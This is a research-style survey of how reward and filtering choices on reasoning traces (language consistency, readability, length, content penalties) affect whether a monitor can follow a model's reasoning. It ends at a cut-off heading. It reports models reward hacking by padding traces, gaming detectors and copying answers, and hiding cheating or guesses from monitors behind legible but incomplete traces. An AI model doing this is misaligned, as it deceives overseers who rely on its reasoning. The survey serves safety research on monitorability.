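Training strongly discourages the mixed-language response, although the reward model scored it as highly as any other. The penalty also changes what the model learns from the other seven responses. Training now slightly encourages the two worst of them, which it would otherwise discourage, because their scores are high compared with −12. The gap in advantage between the best and worst all-English responses shrinks to a quarter of what it was. So while lapses are common, the model learns less about quality from each group that contains one.

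If all eight responses mix languages, they get the same score and the model learns nothing. The rule therefore works only if the model already produces some all-English responses, which fine-tuning on example responses makes likely.

The rule as Nvidia describes it would also penalize some correct answers, such as a reply containing Japanese when someone asks in English how to write "thank you" in Japanese. Unless Nvidia excluded such prompts, the penalty would teach the model to avoid the right answer. Mistral's classifier would probably accept a short Japanese phrase, and DeepSeek's word count would deduct only a little for it. DeepSeek's formula also applies only to the trace, while Nvidia's rule covers the answer too.

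Nvidia didn't publish a test of the penalty alone. Over the whole RLHF stage, the 8-billion-parameter thinking model improved from 56.7% to 67.3% on a version of LiveCodeBench and from 71.6% to 75.1% on the 2025 AIME. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 66.3% to 45.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to overlap between the RLHF prompts and IFEval-style prompts, and also to the reward model's preferences. So reasoning can improve a lot under a severe language penalty, but the gains might have been larger or smaller without it.

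### Comparing the three language rewards

DeepSeek, Mistral and Nvidia all use versions of GRPO, so the strength of their rewards can be compared. When one response in a group of eight lapses, dividing by the group's standard deviation limits its advantage to a minimum of −2.65. Nvidia's penalty brings the advantage close to that minimum in almost any group, whatever the quality of the responses. DeepSeek's reward reaches the minimum only when the responses differ in nothing but language. Mistral's bonus never gets extra weight because the responses are otherwise uniform.

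| | DeepSeek-R1 | Magistral | Nemotron-Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a lapse | Each word outside the target language | Enough foreign text to change the classifier's label | Any non-English token in response to a purely English prompt |
| Cost in reward | Proportional to the share of such words | 0.1 | Score replaced by the batch's lowest minus 10 |
| Can a better answer make up for it? | Usually | Yes | No |

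The size of the penalty matters most where mixing languages helps the model reason. A model that solved more problems by switching languages would earn more reward under Mistral's rule if it kept switching, but under Nvidia's it would have to stop. However, Nvidia applied its rule to general questions, where a second language probably helps less than in mathematics.

### Filters and graders that judge quality

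Alibaba filtered the reasoning traces in Qwen3's cold-start data before reinforcement learning began. It removed traces that showed guesswork, were inconsistent with their final answers, or were incomprehensible. Only the last criterion concerns legibility. Removing inconsistent traces favours a real connection between the reasoning and the answer, which should help a monitor if it has any effect. The rule against guesswork is closer to a content filter, because it removes examples in which a model openly guesses, even when the trace accurately describes what the model did.

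Alibaba later trained Qwen3 with reinforcement learning on about 20 kinds of task, partly to match people's preferences. It did not say whether the graders in that stage read the traces. Safety researchers who reviewed the published training recipes of several open-weight models assumed the graders did, because users can read an open-weight model's traces and Chinese rules restrict what a model may write. That assumption may be wrong, because DeepSeek trained R1 under the same conditions and still hid the trace from one of its graders.

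The same reviewers found clearer evidence for MiniMax-M1. MiniMax began reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers and proper format, then gradually mixed in general tasks scored by reward models. The reviewers think these reward models graded the traces heavily. The reward models also tended to give longer reasoning higher scores, and M1 learned to exploit this by writing more. MiniMax watched for the problem during training and recalibrated the reward model each time it appeared, but the bias was difficult to remove.

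*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that a similar concern led DeepSeek to give up on rewarding individual reasoning steps early in its work on R1. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or to judge whether one was correct, and it concluded that a neural reward for steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking". MiniMax's experience supports that worry, since its model learned to pad its traces because a neural network was grading the text. The padding was unwanted, though less alarming than hiding an intention in the trace.

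### Limits on length

Under the definition used here, a penalty for long responses is also a trace reward if the length includes the trace. Developers seldom discuss it as one because they usually add it to save computing time or to keep the model from reaching its length limit.

Mistral uses a mild length penalty that starts only when a response approaches the maximum length, then rises linearly to 0.1. Mistral raised this starting point twice, from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then to 32,000, because it wanted responses to keep growing. It had found that longer responses tended to earn more reward.

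Moonshot trained Kimi K2, its 2025 model, to keep its responses short. It set a token budget for each type of task, then cut off and penalized any response that exceeded it. Moonshot reasoned that longer responses often aren't worth the extra compute outside reasoning tasks. The safety researchers who reviewed the training recipes called this penalty intense and blamed it for K2's brief reasoning, which runs to a paragraph at most. Moonshot doesn't say how large the penalty is, so the reviewers were judging its strength by its apparent effect.

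K2 is also a borderline case because it doesn't write long traces as R1 does, and Moonshot tested it only in its non-thinking mode. Moonshot did use a separate reward for what it calls faithfulness, in which a judge model looks for factual claims that aren't supported by the material K2 was given. This reward doesn't check whether the reasoning is honest, so a response can pass while giving a false account of how the model reached its answer.

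### A word penalty that exempts the trace

*Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters from JetBrains, a maker of software for programmers. JetBrains treated visible reasoning as a fault in the Instruct version, which should answer directly, and left it alone in the Thinking version, which writes a trace first.

During an early run, the Instruct version began to reason inside its answers. In one mathematics problem it repeatedly wrote "wait" as it considered and rejected possibilities. JetBrains responded by reducing the reward for correct answers that contained words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually", and the reduction grew with the number of these words. DeepSeek had counted some of the same words as signs of reflection when it studied R1-Zero.

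Near the end of training, mathematics responses contained an average of 7.3 such words without the penalty and 0.6 with it. The rate per 1,000 characters fell less sharply, from 0.75 to 0.21. Together these figures imply that the penalty shortened the average response from roughly 9,700 characters to 2,900. The model apparently left out much of the reasoning, not just the telltale words, though it may still have done some of that reasoning without writing it down.

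JetBrains exempted the Thinking version's responses on mathematics and reasoning tasks from the penalty. It also trained the two versions in separate runs that never shared parameters, so what the Instruct version learned could not carry over to the Thinking version. If JetBrains had trained a single model for both modes, a penalty on one mode could have affected the other.

Kojic and colleagues list two adjustments to the scores from their automatic checkers, the word penalty and a length penalty, so there was no reward for language or readability. The length penalty applies near the maximum length, and JetBrains excluded responses over the maximum from training. The Thinking version had also learned from example traces before reinforcement learning started. Its traces were under some pressure, but they were scored less directly than those of R1, Magistral or Nemotron-Cascade.

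### DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3

Developers of the large open-weight models of 2026 have increasingly trained several specialist models and combined them, which makes it harder to identify the training pressure on their reasoning traces. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained separate experts for different domains using supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then merged them into one model through on-policy distillation. Zhipu had earlier done something similar with GLM-4.5, training one expert for reasoning, one for general conversation and one for agentic tasks. The safety researchers who reviewed GLM-4.5's recipe could not tell what pressure each expert's traces had been under.

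In on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the student) generates a response, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of a teacher model. If the response includes the reasoning trace, this applies to every token in the trace. A student can therefore pick up the habit of reasoning in one language from a teacher that was trained to do so, even when the final stage has no language reward. Unlike an outcome reward, distillation also favours the trace that the teacher would have been more likely to generate when two traces lead to the same answer.

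DeepSeek's outline of this process doesn't show whether V4's experts had a language reward, because GRPO can work with any reward. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of technical notes on the model, says that DeepSeek used a generative reward model, a language model that acts as a grader, for tasks whose results are hard to verify. If the grader read the trace, this would amount to a trace reward.

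Users can now adjust the length of the trace. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares versions of the model that reason with different amounts of effort, and DeepSeek says in its model card that it aims to balance reasoning ability against output length. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also offers several levels of effort, and *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning across them. Training must have taught these models when to write shorter traces, and it could have done so with a length penalty or with examples of different lengths.

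Kimi (2026) does not mention a trace reward in its launch post for K3. This is very weak evidence that Moonshot didn't use one, since companies rarely describe their rewards in product announcements. According to the post, Moonshot trained K3 with its earlier thinking preserved, so the model relies on having its old traces available in a long session. Kimi warns that K3's work may become "highly unstable" if the surrounding software fails to return them.

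K3's traces therefore serve as memory both within a step and between steps of a task. An outcome reward at the end of a long task would favour traces that keep information useful for later steps, even though no one scores their wording. That information would not necessarily be in a readable form.

### Practices by developer

Entries below marked "outside review" rely on safety researchers' interpretation of the recipes they reviewed. A developer that mentions no trace reward may still have used one.

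| Developer and model | Property rewarded or filtered | Mechanism | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, R1 | Language | Share of words in the target language, added to the reward | Both reinforcement learning stages | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Language and readability | Rewriting and filtering of example traces | Cold start and rejection sampling | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Harmlessness | Neural grader that reads the trace and the answer | Final reinforcement learning stage | *DeepSeek-R1* |
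| Mistral, Magistral | Language | Bonus of 0.1 if problem, trace and answer match | Reinforcement learning | *Magistral* |
| Mistral, Magistral | Length | Penalty of up to 0.1 near the maximum | Reinforcement learning | *Magistral* |
| Nvidia, Nemotron-Cascade | Language | Lowest score in the batch minus 10 | RLHF | Wang and colleagues |
| Nvidia, Nemotron-Cascade | Finishing within the limit | Reward model reads the trace only if it is unfinished | RLHF | Wang and colleagues |
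| Alibaba, Qwen3 | Comprehensibility, consistency with the answer, absence of guesswork | Filtering of example traces | Cold start | Outside review |
| MiniMax, M1 | Quality as judged by a neural grader | Reward model that scores the trace | Reinforcement learning on general tasks | Outside review |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 | Length of the whole response | Token budget with a penalty for exceeding it | Reinforcement learning | Moonshot's own account |
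| JetBrains, Mellum 2 Thinking | Length; no language or readability reward | Penalty near the maximum | Reinforcement learning | Kojic and colleagues |
| Zhipu, GLM-4.5 | Unclear | Three experts distilled into one model | Expert training and distillation | Outside review |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Unclear | Experts merged by on-policy distillation | Expert training and distillation | DeepSeek |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | None mentioned at launch | Training with earlier traces preserved | Not specified | Kimi |

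## How can rewarding readable text change what a trace tells a monitor?

A monitor can't use a trace it can't read, so language-consistency and readability rewards may help monitoring, even though developers adopted them mainly for users. They may also harm monitoring if the wording they reward tends to reveal less. Which effect is larger depends on what the reward measures and what the model would otherwise have written.

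### The case that these rewards help

Training on outcomes alone does not reward readability, and in some experiments models have begun to mix languages. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on fewer than 5,000 logic puzzles, with rewards only for the answer and the format. Within the first 1,800 steps, Chinese words began to appear in its English responses. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) examined successive versions of Tina-Open-RS1 and found that the model mixed languages more as reinforcement learning went on. Among attempts at the same question, the mixed-language ones earned more reward, so GRPO made them more likely.

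Models can also drift towards English. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* reports that a version of Qwen3-4B trained only for correct answers wrote at most about 3% of its reasoning steps in the question's language when tested on one benchmark in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. An outcome reward favours whichever language works best for the model, whether or not a monitor can read it.

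A language-consistency reward counteracts this with little obvious risk, because it is calculated from a word count, regardless of what the trace reveals. It also keeps traces in a language in which the developer can test its monitor.

The benefit has limits, though. A mixed trace is a bigger obstacle for a human reviewer than for an automated one, because many language models read both Chinese and English. A word count also can't detect the drift in meaning that Korbak describes, where models use ordinary words in idiosyncratic ways. If a model used "packs" to mean something else, its trace would still score 1.0. A judge model that graded clarity might catch this, but it would have to read the content, which creates a different risk.

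### A condition for harmlessness

The case against these rewards is easiest to state with the reward written as r(y) + λ·s(z), a task term on the answer plus a surface term on the trace. Let r be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose training also penalizes movement away from a starting model p₀, with weight β. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that this kind of training amounts to a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the end point as the starting probability multiplied by the exponential of the reward. For a trace and its answer, that means

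p*(z, y) ∝ p₀(z, y) · exp[(r(y) + λ·s(z)) / β].

Summing over the possible answers gives the probability of the trace alone:

p*(z) ∝ p₀(z) · (1 − q + q·e^(1/β)) · exp(λ·s(z)/β),

where q is the chance that the trace leads to a right answer. The factor containing q is the effect of the outcome reward. Two traces that succeed equally often have the same q, so this factor cancels when one compares them, and only the surface score shifts the odds between them.

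Now take traces that succeed equally often and accompany the same behaviour, such as copying an answer from the grader's file. Some disclose the copying and others leave it out. Training multiplies the odds of disclosure by

(average of exp(λ·s/β) over disclosing traces) / (average of exp(λ·s/β) over silent traces),

where both averages are over traces from the starting model. If the ratio is below 1, training favours silence. If the scores are distributed in the same way in both groups, the ratio is exactly 1. This gives the condition for harmlessness: among traces that succeed equally often, the surface score must not depend on what the trace discloses.

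Even a small dependence could have a large effect. In R1's first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and gave the language score a weight of 1. With those values, the formula implies that if two traces are otherwise equal but one has 1% more foreign words, that trace becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to the other than it was at the start of training. This figure is not an estimate for R1, because GRPO rescales rewards, DeepSeek replaced the reference model every 400 steps, and real training stops well short of the end point. But it does show that the penalty for moving away from the starting model offers almost no protection at this setting.

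The two invented sets below use the pen question again. In every attempt, the model copied £8 from an open answer file, so every answer earns full marks. The surface score is the share of words that are in English, not counting prices. 所以 means "so" and 看 means "look at".

| Set | Trace | Discloses the copying? | Language score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The answer file lists £8, so I write £8. | yes | 1.0 | +1.00 |
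| A | The answer file lists £8, 所以 £8. | yes | 0.8 | −1.00 |
| A | Twelve pens make four packs, so the cost is £8. | no | 1.0 | +1.00 |
| A | Four packs, each pack £2, 所以 £8. | no | 0.8 | −1.00 |
| B | The answer file lists £8, so I write £8. | yes | 1.0 | +0.58 |
| B | Not sure, 看 answer file: £8. | yes | 0.8 | −1.73 |
| B | Twelve pens make four packs, so the cost is £8. | no | 1.0 | +0.58 |
| B | Four packs at £2 each cost £8. | no | 1.0 | +0.58 |

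The condition holds in set A. Half the disclosing traces and half the silent ones contain a Chinese word, so the advantages of each kind add up to zero. Training teaches the model to write in English without changing how much it discloses. In set B, the only trace with a Chinese word happens to be a disclosing one. The disclosing traces have a total advantage of −1.15 and the silent ones +1.15, so training on the same word count teaches the model to say less about the copying.

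Set B does harm only if language switching and disclosure of cheating are systematically linked, because chance cases would cancel out over many questions. Such a link is plausible. Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, sometimes changed language completely when it got stuck or noticed a mistake. A model that can't solve a problem is also more likely to look for a way to cheat. If the language switch and the decision to cheat tend to occur in the same passage, a language reward will penalize traces that disclose cheating more often than traces that don't. Nobody seems to have measured whether they occur together.

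A developer could check whether the reward's scores are linked to disclosure of misbehavior by sampling traces in which the model is known to have misbehaved, sorting them by whether they disclose it, and comparing the two groups' scores. One check before training wouldn't be enough, because the model's traces change as it learns and a link could develop later.

### Which trace rewards are most likely to break the condition?

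Language rewards are the least likely to penalize disclosure because their scores don't depend on meaning. They can do so only through a coincidence like the one in set B.

Style filters carry more risk because style varies with subject matter. DeepSeek removed traces that contained code blocks before fine-tuning R1. A model that plans to tamper with a test may well write out the altered test in its trace, so a filter on code blocks could remove traces that reveal tampering more often than other traces. Alibaba's filter against guesswork is riskier still because it comes close to filtering content.

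A judge model that scores readability is riskier still because it reads the trace and may mark down hesitation, confusion or an admitted shortcut as poor writing, even if its instructions mention only clarity. Graders can reward traits that developers did not intend, as when MiniMax's graders favoured longer reasoning. Korbak describes the general danger as optimizing traces "to look nice", which is what a readability judge does.

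A content penalty breaks the condition by design, because it lowers the score when the trace discloses the unwanted thing. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* argues that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by not putting strong optimization pressure on the trace, since it is hard to tell when a trace has become misleading.

This ranking reflects how likely each kind of score is to depend on disclosure, but the damage also depends on the weight λ. Nvidia's language penalty overrides everything else, so even a weak, accidental link to disclosure could make it more harmful than a lightly weighted readability judge with a stronger link.

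### Filtering selects in the same way

Filtering example traces for readability creates the same problem as rewarding readability, even if the developer leaves the trace out of the reward. Suppose a model writes many traces and the developer fine-tunes it only on those that are correct and tidy. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats fine-tuning on filtered samples as reward-weighted training, where each kept example is weighted by its reward, usually 1, and each discarded example by 0. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that fine-tuning only on correct examples raises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective that rewards correct examples with 1 and others with 0. The same argument applies if the filter keeps only examples that are both correct and tidy, and the reward does the same.

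The same condition therefore applies to the filter: a correct trace's chance of being kept must not depend on whether it discloses a shortcut. If 100 out of 1,000 correct traces disclose a shortcut, and the filter keeps 40% of those and 80% of the rest, the training set has 40 disclosing traces out of 760. The disclosure rate has fallen from 10% to about 5%, so the model learns to imitate text that discloses shortcuts about half as often, even though no reward was applied to the traces.

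Filtering is milder than a reward in one respect, because it happens once or twice, while a reward acts at every training step. Rewriting is harder to compare with a reward. When DeepSeek had a language model polish R1's cold-start traces, the polishing could have removed a revealing sentence from a trace that passed the filter, and counting the discarded traces would not show that loss.

### Does the mixed-language text do useful work?

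Suppose a model would have written a step of its reasoning in Chinese, but the reward discourages it. The model may fail to carry out the step, write it in English, or carry it out inside the network without writing it down. If it fails to carry out the step, accuracy should fall. If it writes the step in English, a monitor that reads English can follow the trace more easily. If it carries out the step without writing it down, accuracy holds up but the trace omits part of the reasoning, which is bad for monitoring. Accuracy figures alone can't be used to tell whether the model wrote the step in English or left it out of the trace.

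Li and colleagues tested whether mixing languages helps. They gave several models the 500 math problems in MATH500 in both Chinese and English, removed the mathematical notation from the traces, and counted switches between the two languages.

| Model | Training | Chinese problems with a switch | Switches per Chinese problem | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining only | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
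| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The same, plus the language reward | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

Almost all the mixing was English inside Chinese traces. On English problems, QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages in 0.6% of cases and R1 in none. So the mixing in these tests would mostly have made the traces easier for an English speaker to follow.

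DeepSeek introduced its reward because R1-Zero mixed languages, yet in these figures R1 switched languages far more often. Li and colleagues suggest that their sampling method, which always picks the most probable next token, may explain the discrepancy. Another partial explanation is in the last column, where R1's share of foreign tokens is less than half of R1-Zero's. DeepSeek's formula penalizes the share of foreign words, so it penalizes many one-word switches less than a single long passage in the other language.

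To test whether mixing languages affects accuracy, Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from producing English words when it answered Chinese problems. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems (p = 0.0017). But on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, the all-Chinese traces did better than the mixed ones. They also trained a small classifier to predict whether a language switch at a given point would help or hurt. Using it to guide the model's switches raised accuracy by 2.92 points.

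Some switches have an obvious use. The model wrote "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese sentence, where the Chinese equivalents are more ambiguous and take two tokens instead of one. It also used English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division". A model could easily learn to do without these small conveniences. Blocking words in a finished model gives it no chance to learn, so the loss of 5.6 points probably overstates the loss from a language reward applied during training. R1's reward, which was applied during training, came with only a slight loss on coding.

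Xie and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that language mixing "significantly decreases reasoning ability" and that developers should penalize it. They compared the answer rewards of their logic-puzzle model's responses with and without particular words, and responses containing certain foreign words generally scored lower. But this is only a correlation. Responses containing the word "recheck" also scored low, which they attributed to the model being unsure of its answer. The same explanation could apply to the foreign words, especially if the model switches languages when it is stuck. Blocking words is the better test because researchers change the text and measure the result.

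The choice of language matters more when the question is in neither English nor Chinese. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) covers 15 languages, 18 subjects and seven levels of difficulty, and finds more mixing in harder tasks and in scientific subjects. It also tests the effect of restricting a model to one script. On Hindi questions, a 70-billion-parameter model from the R1 family scored 0.33 with no restriction, 0.71 when restricted to the Latin alphabet, and 0.03 when restricted to Hindi's own script. For questions in English, French or Chinese, restricting the model to the question's script barely lowered scores. Since many languages use the Latin alphabet, these experiments test which script suits the model more than they test the effect of mixing languages.

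Raising the language requirement gradually during training can reduce the loss of accuracy. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* compares Qwen3-8B runs with and without a 0.1 language bonus, a comparison that Mistral left out for its own model. Averaged over the five languages on the MMATH benchmark, the bonus raised the share of reasoning steps in the user's language from about 7% to 98% and lowered accuracy from 40.0% to 31.8%. A method that required 10% of the steps to be in the user's language at first, and gradually raised this to 95%, reached almost the same consistency with 38.3% accuracy.

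In *ReasonXL*, Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) switched the reasoning of two small models entirely from English to German, Italian, Spanish or French. They fine-tuned the models on translated traces, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward that included a language score.

| Model and language | English reasoning | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
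| SmolLM3-3B, German | 63.5 | 55.8 | 63.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B, Italian | 64.9 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B, Spanish | 66.0 | 62.5 | 63.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B, French | 64.5 | 60.9 | 61.8 |
| OpenThinker3-7B, German | 59.9 | 42.6 | 60.7 |
| OpenThinker3-7B, Italian | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.7 |
| OpenThinker3-7B, Spanish | 69.9 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| OpenThinker3-7B, French | 67.9 | 45.4 | 58.7 |

German and Italian ended up matching or beating English. Gurgurov and colleagues say that Spanish and French recovered most of the loss from fine-tuning, but in their own scores only OpenThinker3-7B in French recovered more than half. The comparison also somewhat favors the new languages, because the English-reasoning models didn't get the extra training.

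So models can put most of their reasoning into another language, given the right training. Some evidence suggests that they rephrase it and keep the underlying process much the same. In the study of the gradual method, the trained model's internal activity was compared with its activity on English text. In the middle layers, the resemblance was about as strong as in a model that reasoned in English. In the upper layers, closest to the output, it was weaker than in any other model compared. That pattern fits a model that works in much the same way and changes language near the end. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* finds that, when models write freely, the mixture of scripts in the trace mirrors the mixture inside the network. A strict language reward would then make the text a slightly less direct record of the processing, though possibly a more readable one.

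Neither finding rules out that the rewarded model has stopped writing down some of the reasoning steps it uses. Researchers could test for this by deleting or altering parts of the traces of models trained with and without the reward, then checking whether the rewarded model's answers depend less on its trace.

### Satisfying the detector without satisfying the reader

A language reward can also fail to keep a trace in one language, as it did with M-Thinker. On one mathematics question in Thai, the model reached the correct answer through a trace that changed language within almost every line. The language detector still gave the text a 0.9999995 probability of being Thai.

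Once the detector labeled a trace as Thai, adding more Thai did not increase the language reward. Meanwhile, the judge model's score for matching English reasoning gave M-Thinker an incentive to keep its English and Chinese. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* describes the same kind of language reward, used without a judge's score of this kind, as "largely effective". A coarse measure can be gamed, but whether a model does so depends on what the other rewards encourage.

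On a stricter measure, which counts only correct answers with at least 80% of their steps in the target language, M-Thinker scored 38.2%. At a threshold of 95%, its score fell to 22.9%. The score of the model trained with the plain language bonus fell much less, from 31.6% to 27.2%.

DeepSeek's word ratio has no such threshold, since every foreign word lowers it, but padding can inflate it. Ten English words of filler would raise the mixed pen trace from 0.57 to 0.82 with all the Chinese still there. DeepSeek doesn't report that R1 did this, but models do exploit simple rules about the trace. Xie and colleagues found that under an early version of their format reward, their model repeated the question or wrote "thinking process here" where its reasoning should have been.

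Nothing was hidden in M-Thinker's Thai trace, and a monitor that reads all three languages could probably have followed much of it. But a developer who checks readability with the same detector that supplied the reward may believe the traces are readable when they aren't. The gradual method's researchers tested for this in their own model, whose reward counted lines, by looking for English packed into a few long lines. Its longest lines were longer than those of the other models in four of the five languages. The detector labelled at least 96.7% of these lines as the target language, which is weak evidence because M-Thinker's mixed-language trace had also passed it, but a separate check by DeepSeek-V3 found mixed language in no more than 1.6%.

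## What do experiments show about the cost in monitorability?

No published experiment seems to have compared the monitorability of two models that differ only in whether training included a language-consistency or readability reward. DeepSeek's ablation compared such a pair, but only on language consistency and accuracy. So nobody knows whether these rewards reduce monitorability, or by how much. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on other trace rewards and from tests that make a model reason in a particular language without training it to.

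### Penalties on unwanted thoughts

OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalizing unwanted thoughts can remove them from the trace while the behaviour continues. This finding is directly relevant to content penalties such as R1's safety reward.

The result shows that scoring a trace's text can change the text without changing the behaviour. It applies to language rewards only by analogy, because they also score the text, by counting words, but their scores don't depend on what the trace says. A language reward would do the same harm only if traces that disclose misbehaviour also tended to mix languages more.

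### What a legibility score can show

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a method in which a language model grades each trace from 0 to 4 on two properties. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the trace unaided, and a high score requires the trace to be in the language of the question. Coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the model's answer. The researchers grade only traces that lead to correct answers on hard questions, because a model may not need its trace on easy ones, and wrong answers often come with confused traces that reflect a lack of ability.

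Here is roughly how the rubric would grade some invented traces for the pen question, asked in English.

| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Complete working in English | 4 | 4 |
| The same working in German | 0 | 4 |
| The same working, half in English and half in Chinese | 2 | 4 |
| "Four packs cost £8." | 4 | 2 |
| Complete working in English, by a model that copied £8 from an answer file | 4 | 4 |

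The German trace gets 0 for legibility however clear its German is. Emmons and colleagues chose this rule because a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language. The rubric therefore checks for much the same thing as a language-consistency reward, so a model trained with that reward should score higher for legibility even if its traces are no more faithful than before.

The last trace in the table gets the maximum score on both scales and would completely mislead a monitor. Emmons and colleagues say that their scores don't measure faithfulness or resistance to deliberate evasion, which need separate tests. They also advise developers not to train on the scores, since a measure tends to become less reliable once a model learns to maximize it. Nine months before the rubric came out, DeepSeek had released a model trained on something close to the language half of the legibility score.

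With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, R1 got 99.2% of the rubric's marks for legibility and 98.1% for coverage, while Alibaba's Qwen3 235B got 97.3% and 95.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded both slightly lower, giving R1 97.8% for legibility and Qwen3 93.6%. R1 was the only one of the five models tested that the grader found switching languages. It occasionally slipped into Chinese despite being trained not to.

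According to the comments on Qwen3, the model seemed to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess in some traces, and claimed to remember intermediate results from textbooks in others. Alibaba had filtered traces that showed guesswork out of Qwen3's cold-start data, and a model that imitates only traces without visible guesses might well learn to disguise its own. This is only a suspicion, because there is no unfiltered Qwen3 to compare it with, and models may hide guesses without any such filter.

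Legibility scores may soon become a standard public measure. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish their average score on the 0–4 scale, using a grader calibrated against human ratings, and notes that Google DeepMind already reports legibility this way. A language reward would improve this score, so readers would need to know about the reward, and see some measure of what the traces leave out, before treating the score as evidence about monitoring.

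### Readable traces that leave things out

Traces can be almost perfectly legible and still give a monitor very little information. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on three tasks, each with a flaw that let the model earn reward by cheating. In the coding task, the model could see two of the three tests and write code that passed only those. In the mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number as correct. In the third task, the model had to translate a mathematical statement into the formal language Lean, but the checker tested only whether the result compiled, so a trivial statement would pass.

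One experiment compared three reward schemes. The first rewarded only the outcome. The second also rewarded the model when a monitor reading the trace judged that it wasn't cheating. The third added a reward for informative traces, based on mutual information, which here measures how much a reader can learn about the output from the trace beyond what they could learn from the question alone.

For output o, trace z and question x, the informativeness score is

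log p(o | x, z) − log [average of p(o | x, z′) over all traces z′ for the same question],

divided by the length of the output. Suppose a model writes four traces for a question. Its output has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.3, so before the division the score is log 3, or about 1.1. If the output is equally likely after all four traces, the score is zero. A trace therefore earns this reward only by pointing to its own output more strongly than the other traces do.

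GPT-5.4-mini graded the trained models on the 0–4 rubric. Each cell below gives legibility first, then coverage.

| Rewards | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 4.00 / 0.81 | 3.97 / 2.13 | 4.00 / 0.98 |
| Outcome and monitor | 4.00 / 1.67 | 3.95 / 3.27 | 4.00 / 0.97 |
| Outcome, monitor and informativeness | 3.99 / 2.60 | 3.95 / 3.33 | 4.00 / 2.47 |

Legibility barely changed, while coverage ranged from 0.81 to 3.33. A developer who tracked only legibility could hardly have distinguished traces that contained most of the reasoning from traces that contained almost none.

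Coverage can also be a misleading measure of monitorability. In the mathematics task, adding the monitor's score to the reward raised coverage by more than a point but made the monitor less accurate. The traces contained more reasoning, but some of it didn't match what the model went on to do. The informativeness reward kept the monitor's accuracy high in the coding and mathematics tasks, but its benefit was less clear in the Lean task.

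The first row is also relevant to language rewards because it shows that a trace can become harder to monitor even when no reward scores it. In the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply under the outcome reward alone. The researchers used small models in situations built to encourage cheating and gave them examples or hints of how to cheat, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary training. But a fair test of a language reward still has to compare a model trained with it to one trained for just as long on outcomes alone. A comparison with the model before training would wrongly attribute the damage from outcome training to the language reward.

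Anwar and colleagues also checked whether a model would game the informativeness reward by copying its answer into the trace. They trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B for 500 steps on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, under three prompts.

| What the prompt told the model | Traces with two or more copies of the answer | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the grading | 3.8% | 3.94 | 3.81 |
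| The grader rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable | 55.1% | 3.96 | 3.52 |
| How the score works and how to exploit it | 26.0% | 3.95 | 3.81 |

Copying became up to 14 times as common, while legibility changed by no more than 0.02. The copying did little harm. A judge model found deliberate gaming in about 1% of traces at most, and informativeness changed little, because repeating an answer gains nothing when the other traces lead to the same one. The prompt's wording may also explain some of the increase. Under the most detailed prompt, a model trained only on outcomes made repeated copies in 2.0% of traces, but the researchers didn't run that control for the prompt that produced 55.1%. Still, the test shows that a model's traces can change a great deal in response to a reward with almost no change in the legibility score.

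### A length penalty before and after

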